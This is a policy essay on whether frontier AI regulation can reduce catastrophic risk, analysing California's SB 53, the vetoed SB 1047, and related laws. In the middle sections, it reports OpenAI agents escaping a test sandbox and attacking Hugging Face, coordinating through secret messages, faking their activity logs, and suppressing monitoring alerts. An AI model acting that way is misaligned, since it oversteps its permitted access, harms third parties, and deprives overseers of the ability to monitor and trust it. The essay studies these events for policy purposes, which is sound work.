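# Can any AI regulation be expected to help when nobody knows which measures reduce risk?

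## What the doubt is, and what a regulation would have to achieve

Frontier AI regulation is the set of existing and proposed rules for companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. A model's developer is the company that trains it, as distinct from the many firms that adapt or use it. The rules discussed here are meant to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or very large damage.

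Such damage could happen in two ways. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) separates misuse, where people use an AI system to do something dangerous, from misalignment, where the system itself acts at the expense of human interests. Misalignment becomes loss of control when the developer or user cannot stop the system in time. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal evaluation got around their restrictions and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

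Many people who accept that AI is dangerous doubt that any particular law would make it less so. This doubt has three versions, and people shift between them. The mildest is that nobody knows how much a given regulation would lower the risk. A stronger version is that nobody knows whether it would lower the risk or raise it, which we can call sign uncertainty because the effect could be positive or negative. The strongest is that nobody should expect any regulation to lower the risk at all.

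Hardly anyone, even among people who want regulation, disputes the mildest version of the doubt. Developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk in documents called safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the effectiveness of these frameworks is uncertain and notes that outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers follow them.

Some supporters of regulation also doubt whether particular measures would do more good than harm. One of them, Muehlhauser, worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and sat on the board of the developer Anthropic. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he listed measures ranging from licences for frontier models to off switches for large computing clusters, and warned that there were many ways these ideas could turn out net-negative even if his general picture of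 the situation was right. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip-making and AI research, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could return him to his earlier view.

A rule can be expected to reduce risk even when nobody knows how much it would help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule has one chance in four of cutting the probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and otherwise does nothing. Most likely it will not help at all, yet the expected reduction is a quarter of a percentage point. The expected reduction would fall to zero only if the rule could also make things worse, with harms likely and large enough to cancel the benefits. This would be the case if it also had one chance in four of raising the probability to 6%. Whether a rule carries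 such a risk is a judgement about how the world works, and not knowing how much the rule would help is no basis for assuming that it does.

The same goes for not knowing which of ten proposals works. If one reduces risk and the other nine do nothing, a legislator who picks at random still lowers the expected risk a little, even though she will probably pick one that does nothing. If some of the nine increase risk, picking at random can raise the expected risk instead, depending on how many are harmful and how harmful they are.

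### The people who say it cannot work

The best-known academic statement of the flat denial that regulation can help is *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, a chapter in the Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence (2022). It argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research threaten human existence, partly because the threats are neither imminent nor probable, so their rules would hold back progress in AI. It adds that a country that regulated alone might give rogue nations an advantage, and that an international agreement would fail because nobody can verify that no prohibited research is going on in another country. The chapter instead recommends subsidizing AI that is not an existential threat, on the ground that such work will build knowledge of the dangers.

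The legal scholar John McGinnis had made much the same case twelve years earlier. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he called prohibitions "certain to be ineffective" under the technology and geopolitics of the day. He thought they would be harder to police than nuclear arms control, because building a bomb takes heavy infrastructure while AI research "can be done in a garage". He also argued that government doesn't know enough to write clear requirements for a safe AI project.

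The garage example now looks dated. In 2023 Muehlhauser suggested that a frontier model might be defined as one trained with as much computation as a billion dollars would buy, and proposed that government track the chips. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short history of the debate, credits Scherer with anticipating this in 2015, when he argued that AI research becomes easier to regulate the more large corporations and governments dominate it. "Not imminent" is also harder to defend at the end of a year in which, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set out legislation to slow his own industry down.

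The premise about knowledge has held up much better, but it also counts against the chapter's own remedy. An official who cannot tell dangerous research from harmless research cannot tell which research to subsidise either. McGinnis recognised this difficulty and left the choice to panels of computer and cognitive scientists, on the model of medical research grants. But if such panels can sort projects for grants, a regulator could hire them to sort projects for approval. It is a fair point for subsidies that a bad grant may well do less harm than a bad prohibition, but the harm is not always small. Muehlhauser, who favours public money for safety research, warns that loosely specified funding can widen the gap between what AI systems can do and anyone's ability to control them.

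Regulators' ignorance can also be a reason for stricter regulation. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued in November 2026 that rules which judge models case by case must fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams reports their worry that, under Amodei's proposals, companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". They start from nearly the same premise as the handbook chapter, but they object that the proposals do not halt dangerous development.

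Tabarrok's essay is more about incentives than knowledge. Most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects governments to neglect the risk, while military rivalry pushes them to develop AI themselves. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, where governments cracked down on civilian use and raced each other to build weapons. He also takes the environmental movement of the 1970s as a reasonable upper bound on what safety campaigners could hope to achieve. He writes that the law it won, the National Environmental Policy Act, now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels, with exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms.

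This is a real mechanism for harm, which the handbook chapter offers less of. But the example is a single law, chosen because it turned out badly, so we can't infer from it how often laws do. A commenter on the essay objected that firms care only about the next quarter's profit, and asked why we should trust them instead. Tabarrok replied that firms have reason to look ahead because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A retiring farmer who has depleted his soil, for example, gets less for the farm. Tabarrok granted that firms' incentives are still badly off in important ways, but he questioned whether government can be relied on to improve them. That is the right question, and two examples are not enough to answer it.

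Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with where regulation was heading, gave the usual reply. He wrote that everyone in the debate knows regulation often goes wrong, but that worlds that do not regulate are "even more doomed". The researcher Richard Ngo distrusted arguments of that form. In his view, the regulation that the most pessimistic people would consider sufficient has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments turn out worse than companies at making AI systems safe. He was not sure how high that chance is. Kokotajlo answered that the same standard would mean objecting to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

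The surgery comparison makes regulation look somewhat better supported than it is, because surgeons have a record of which operations work and nobody has a comparable record for rules against AI catastrophe. Still, the two men differed more in tone than in substance. Ngo was talking about rules strong enough to remove the danger with high confidence. Kokotajlo did not want more regulation in general. His minimal proposal, which is unlikely to lead to totalitarianism, was that developers should report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can run a secret project.

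Legal and policy scholars make this reply more formally. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the belief that a country becomes secure by dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, takes the worry about growth seriously and concludes that it calls for prudent, effective rules rather than none. A doubter can still answer that even if the unregulated course is bad, and so leaves room for a rule to help, it doesn't follow that anyone has such a rule.

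### Help, measured against a baseline

Some of this quarrel goes away once "help" has a definition. Write *H*₀ for the expected harm from AI catastrophes without the rule, and *H*₁ for the expected harm with it, where expected harm means the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Then

help = *H*₀ − *H*₁.

A rule helps if its result is positive, is useless if the result is zero, and does harm if it is negative. The formula leaves out money, delay and lost benefits, which are counted separately, so a rule can help and still not be worth adopting.

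The difficult term is *H*₀, the baseline of what would happen without the rule, because developers sometimes act voluntarily and governments can act without new statutes. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for the sake of security and alignment. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

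*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) openly defends doing less, on the ground that the common law, the general body of judge-made rules, already contains the best tools for governing new technology. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank, likewise holds that existing law addresses most AI-related harms. This claim differs from the handbook chapter's. It holds that new rules are unnecessary because existing law is already good, and someone could accept that while believing that regulation works well.

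A rule that orders developers to do what they already do adds nothing until the point when they would otherwise have stopped. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and an informal deal with the White House lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

### Four things that have to go right

For a rule to beat the baseline, four conditions have to hold.

**Reach.** The rule has to apply to the right systems at the right times. The July breach happened during an internal evaluation, so a rule about public releases would not have covered it. Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a developer may use a model in its own research. Lorica, a self-described sceptic of new regulation, likewise argues that public use may not reveal what happens when the model gets access to the developer's research tools and training systems. Rules also lose reach over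 time. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

**A regulation has to change somebody's conduct.** It won't if it copies existing practice, if nobody enforces it, or if nobody can say what it forbids. Lorica is not sure what a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving the process that produces better AI systems) would prohibit without a definition. For example, it is unclear whether the ban would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline.

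**Effect.** The new conduct has to lower the risk. A developer can run every test the law demands and learn nothing about the danger. Lorica warns of this with an example from finance, where banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage securities received top grades.

For a regulation to reduce risk, other people's reactions to it must not cancel the reduction. LessWrong's history cites Kaushal and Nolan, who observed in 2015 that rules on developing human-level AI give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them. Rivals abroad can also speed up.

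If each of the four conditions has a 70% chance of holding, and whether one holds doesn't affect the chances of the others, the probability that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

| What happens | Chance | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule misses the systems or moments that matter | 30% | Useless |
| It reaches them, but conduct stays the same | 21% | Useless |
| Conduct changes, but the change does not lower risk | 15% | Useless, or harmful if the requirement is mistaken |
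| The change would lower risk, but responses elsewhere cancel the gain | 10% | Useless, or harmful if the responses outweigh the gain |
| All four conditions hold | 24% | Helps |

The multiplication treats the conditions as independent, and they probably are not. A capable, well-staffed regulator makes all of them more likely, which can raise the joint probability towards 70%. The conditions can also conflict, because a stricter rule changes conduct more but provokes a stronger reaction, and the joint probability can then fall well below 24%. The 70% for each condition is invented in any case. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of bad outcomes, a situation known as deep uncertainty that needs its own decision rules.

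### Useless is not the same as harmful

On these numbers, the doubter is right that the rule will probably fail. But in half of all cases, it misses its target or changes nobody's behaviour, and the risk stays roughly where it was. In those cases the public has paid for inspectors and paperwork, and small firms may struggle with the fixed costs, but no catastrophe has become more likely.

A rule raises the risk only if the requirement is mistaken, so that developers who obey it do something more dangerous than they would have done otherwise, or if somebody responds to the rule in a way that adds more risk than the rule removes. A rule that changes nothing inside the companies can still do harm in the second way, if a worthless certificate makes the public or a customer less cautious. This is the "stamp of approval" worry, and it is why the table includes the word "usual".

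If half of the cases in the table's two mixed rows end in actual harm, the rule has about one chance in eight of doing harm and nearly one in four of helping. The harm would then have to be about twice as large as the help before the rule's expected harm exceeded its expected benefit. It might be that large, since Ngo's totalitarian outcome would far exceed twice the benefit of any reporting rule. But anyone who makes this objection has to explain how the rule would lead to the harm and give some reason to think that likely. Saying "we don't know whether this works" does neither, so doubt about effectiveness is not enough to establish sign uncertainty.

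Winter and Bullock rely on this difference when they argue that, given what is at stake, a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the money spent on a policy many times over, even if the other 95% is pure waste. The arithmetic works if failure means only waste, but not if even a small part of that 95% is a disaster, and they do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive interventions. They add that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. This matters for useless rules too, because a useless rule can stay in force for decades and take the place of something better.

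Lorica's doubts about regulation vary widely from measure to measure, which a general theory of whether regulation works would miss. He puts a low probability on AI catastrophe and prefers existing law, yet he calls security requirements for training the least controversial proposals and would support mandatory reports of serious incidents. He is unsure how an insurance market for AI harms would work and expects little support for bans on whole categories of customers.

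So each measure has to be assessed separately. What would developers, courts and officials have done without it? Does it cover the systems and the moments where the danger arises? Did anyone change their behavior because of it, and is there evidence, or at least a sound argument, that the change lowers the chance of catastrophe? Who might respond to the measure, and how? If it fails, does it leave the risk unchanged, or is there an identifiable way for it to make things worse?

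## California's transparency law and the Hugging Face breach

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, publish part of that account and send another part to the state. It does not set a minimum level of safety or ban any kind of model. Officials can ask a company which safeguards it uses without knowing which ones work, so this ought to be the easiest kind of law to accept for people who doubt that anyone knows how to reduce AI risk. Six and a half months after the law took effect, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require the company to report the breach.

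### What developers have to write down

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires these developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), and how it manages the risk from using its own models internally.

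With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay that amount.

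The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum, so a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. This is roughly right, although a company that changes its framework has to publish a justification within 30 days, and journalists and legislators can at least see a public retreat.

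*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" that underlies the case for so mild a law. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report argues that the first law should therefore produce evidence for the next one. Under this approach, developers design their own precautions, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and disclose their reasoning. Officials then check those claims, so that legislators know more when they write later rules.

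In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, likened this to the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for research to hold off legislation. When the state assembly considered SB 53, critics argued that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

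Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell drew the same parallel in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and concluded that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. Bommasani and colleagues, who are friendlier to evidence-based policy, wrote in *Science* that year that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. So people who want evidence before rules and people who suspect that this demand is a way to stall can both support a law like SB 53. They disagree about how much else to do while the evidence comes in.

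Both groups need the law to produce evidence that somebody has checked, and SB 53 requires little of it. An earlier draft required yearly third-party audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text only requires a company to disclose how much it involved outsiders, and allows it to involve none.

As far as outsiders could tell, SB 53 had changed little by the summer of 2026. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that some did so inconsistently. SB 53 made publication mandatory and made it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, but it did not stop companies from promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades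 developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the assembly's privacy committee, said that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Why the breach did not count

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability. To measure that ability accurately, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment without access to the open internet. The models attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or break into another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without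 help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement five days later.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That threshold depends on the four kinds of event that SB 53 counts as critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, within days of OpenAI's announcement.

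One kind of incident the law covers is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the breach, so this clause doesn't cover it, regardless of what the intruders accessed.

Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. SB 53 limits that term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's models committed an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below either threshold, and the statute excludes losses in the value of a company's shares.

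The list also includes loss of control, but only where it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but that alone did not meet SB 53's standard.

The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that does not require someone to have been harmed already. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

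In July it was hard to say whether the models had deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. At the end of August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a message board where they left one another secret messages, that some 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs look much more like deception than anything known when Snow testified.

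People also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading, because the exception covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in a model's abilities increases what it could do in a catastrophe, and that an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One could argue that a model which has just taken two of the three routes the statute lists has demonstrated exactly the risk in question. Both readings are defensible, since SB 53 doesn't say how large an increase must be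 to count as material. The first person to apply the test is a lawyer at the company that would have to report.

Often nobody can tell whether an incident reveals a greater danger until someone has investigated it, and the report should prompt that investigation. This is a particularly serious problem for an evidence-first law like SB 53, which California passed because it did not know enough about the risks. The drafters still had to decide in advance which events would be informative, and they mostly chose events that would be major news anyway. A government can ask for evidence without knowing which safeguards work, but it has to know roughly what to ask about.

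The mistake was small and avoidable, though. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post written after the governor signed the bill, records that late amendments added a requirement of death or injury to the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach as a loss of control. This counts more against the text California passed than against compulsory reporting.

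Correcting the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed, takes new legislation. Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute does provide for the state's Department of Technology to review definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies fall under the law, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Even then, the department can only make recommendations.

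Arnold and Llerena would prefer to base the duty to report on what people could learn from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and their own security failures. They argue that the trigger can be broad when the law requires only a short report, and that legislators should keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

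### What came out anyway

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to give the Office of Emergency Services the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, so a 15-day period counted from that discovery would have ended around the beginning of August. By then the company had already disclosed the incident publicly. The report would have been exempt from requests under the state's public records law.

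For this one incident, the baseline was better than the law. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion because it was the victim, and OpenAI then disclosed it too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, then published the account of the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI had invited them to investigate. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.

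However, a company decides how much it discloses voluntarily. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their work but said that it did not establish what OpenAI knew and when. Reuters made public another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, and SB 53 did not cover it either.

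There is also the question of which companies volunteer. Arnold and Llerena observe that a developer which discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one which keeps quiet, so a voluntary system puts a price on candour. A compulsory one would spread that price over everybody. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had ever disclosed a model escaping its confinement, and it was careful to add that silence from the others did not mean nothing had happened. Federal law does little to fill this gap. A company may have no clear duty to publish alarming behaviour that it discovers in testing if no investor, consumer or personal data is affected, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

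*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes a gap that a better definition of an incident would not close. The state laws make developers report certain incidents, but they do not settle what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Under SB 53's one duty to preserve information, a company that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require a company to keep the logs of a model that has escaped, and in July the agents falsified some of those logs. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying records.

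The state also has odd arrangements for using what it learns. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. SB 53 doesn't provide for sharing the summaries of risk from internal use in the same way, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Those summaries are the part of the law most relevant to what went wrong in July, when a company lost control of models it was testing on its own premises. If the purpose is to inform future legislation, they are going to office staff rather than to the legislators who could use them.

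Employees could in principle supply information that official reports leave out. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The protection is quite strong for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a warning contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

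The law's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team still has an older protection for reporting breaches of the law, but it is of little use when an incident falls below the reporting threshold, because the company broke no law by not reporting it. The special protection does not cover contractors, former employees or disclosures to newspapers.

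### Enforcement, and the ways a weak law could do harm

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on law that long predates California's first AI statute. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Press coverage of the suit mentions no claim under SB 53, and no penalty under that law had become public by early December.

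This supports the view that existing law is enough, since a general rule against unfair business practices covered conduct that a statute written for AI had missed. But the state applied the rule four months late, and with the help of facts that OpenAI had chosen to publish. Attorney General Bonta complains in the suit that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's lack of transparency. He made that complaint ten months after the transparency law took effect, so the law has not done what its supporters hoped.

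His complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this in ordinary use, it comes closer to the clause on deception than the Hugging Face breach does, because it involves the developer's own monitoring and may have happened outside an evaluation. Whether OpenAI reported it to the state is confidential. The first public sign of whether any developer has reported anything will be an anonymised summary, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce every year from 1 January 2027.

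A law can also reduce what people learn. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and one reader of the forum post worried that this gives companies a reason to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. Others replied that companies cannot avoid it entirely, because the law also requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments, and that it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The risk that companies will say less is real but probably small, since OpenAI later published a good deal more about its models' misconduct than SB 53 required.

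A more plausible danger is that companies will promise less. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective*, a forum post about New York's similar law, argues that a developer that can be punished for violating its own framework does best to write one that is hard to violate. Arnold and Llerena describe a related incentive. If a company must report only the risk assessments it makes, and no rule sets how thorough they should be, it can save itself trouble by making fewer or less careful ones. SB 53 has this form because it calls for a summary of "any assessment" of internal use.

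These incentives could leave the public slightly worse informed than under a purely voluntary system. They are far from making a catastrophe likely, and nobody has yet shown that a company acted on them. False reassurance would be a worse effect. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it might create a "false sense of security", an objection that seems to fit SB 53 better. But few people are reassured when an official tells a public hearing that the law did not apply to the most striking AI incident of the year. On the evidence so far, SB 53 has been close to useless against the danger that appeared in July, and there is little sign that it has been harmful.

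### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

A supporter can reply that SB 53 was meant only as a beginning. Ziosi and colleagues write that it will not and should not be the last chapter, and what followed the breach looks at first like a success for that strategy. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law. According to the blogger Goryachev, the company requested monitoring of frontier models while developers are still training and evaluating them, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both changes would extend the law to the stage at which the breach happened. They would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which may be part of the reason OpenAI wants them.

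In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would have the state set baseline standards, establish independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. They also address several gaps the breach exposed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a wider duty to report incidents, a deadline of 48 hours rather than 15 days for reporting critical incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees.

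Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this was law at the start of December. The legislature was due back on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

New York's law is less encouraging. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and improves on California's law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large ones must register with a new state office, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. But the Act defines such an incident exactly as California does, so a second Hugging Face breach would raise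 the same doubts in New York. When the legislature passed the bill in 2025, ARI praised it for requiring a company's safety protocols to be reasonable, which SB 53 does not do. Yet the duties that Bot Mutiny describes, which are to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents, are largely the same as California's. New York appears to have remodelled its stronger bill on California's weaker law. Illinois also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, though it added yearly audits.

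Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect. Beaman and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 1983 and found that the effect was weak, and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite of the expected one. The experiments involved individuals asked for favours, whereas a legislature has lobbyists, elections and changing members. The finding gives no particular reason to expect that a state that has passed a weak law will later pass a strong one.

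The breach explains most of the change in California, because it was public, had a victim, and was followed by similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta. SB 53's contribution is less clear. It gave the state an office to receive reports and gave legislators a specific text to correct, and it let Bauer-Kahan's committee ask an official a precise question and get an embarrassing answer. But it also gave the governor's office a defense when reporters asked about the veto of SB 1047, and the office cited SB 53 as proof that he had acted. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have advanced state policy by about two years.

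They may be right, but their comparison assumes that Newsom could have been persuaded to sign SB 1047. If the realistic alternative in 2025 was no law at all, SB 53 had little downside and left the state slightly better prepared to respond. If a stronger bill would otherwise have passed, SB 53 may have set California back two years.

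## Liability for catastrophic harm, from SB 1047 to the 2026 bills

A legislature that doesn't know which precautions work can make developers pay for the harm their models cause and leave the choice of precautions to them. A company that expects to pay for any catastrophe it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to make one less likely, and it knows its own systems better than any official does. People harmed by an AI system can already sue for negligence, so a new liability rule helps only if it makes developers expect to pay more, or more often, than they do now.

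Strict liability requires a court to know less than negligence does. It makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a judge or jury must decide what reasonable care would have been.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, used the negligence standard. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million would have had to take reasonable care that the models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a poorly supervised model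 doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against intruders, write a safety protocol that included tests, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The developer could not release the model or put it to ordinary use while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

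The bill did not specify which tests or safeguards were enough. To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether staff followed it, how rigorously the company investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. With that comparison, the court would not have needed its own theory of AI safety, but a whole industry can be careless. The bill made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so the court could still have found common practice inadequate.

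The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 and could have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computation, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million. Because an imminent threat was enough, the state could have acted before a catastrophe, while the company could still pay.

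The assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill sorted models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their use, so it would exempt small models in dangerous settings but impose heavy duties on large models doing harmless work.

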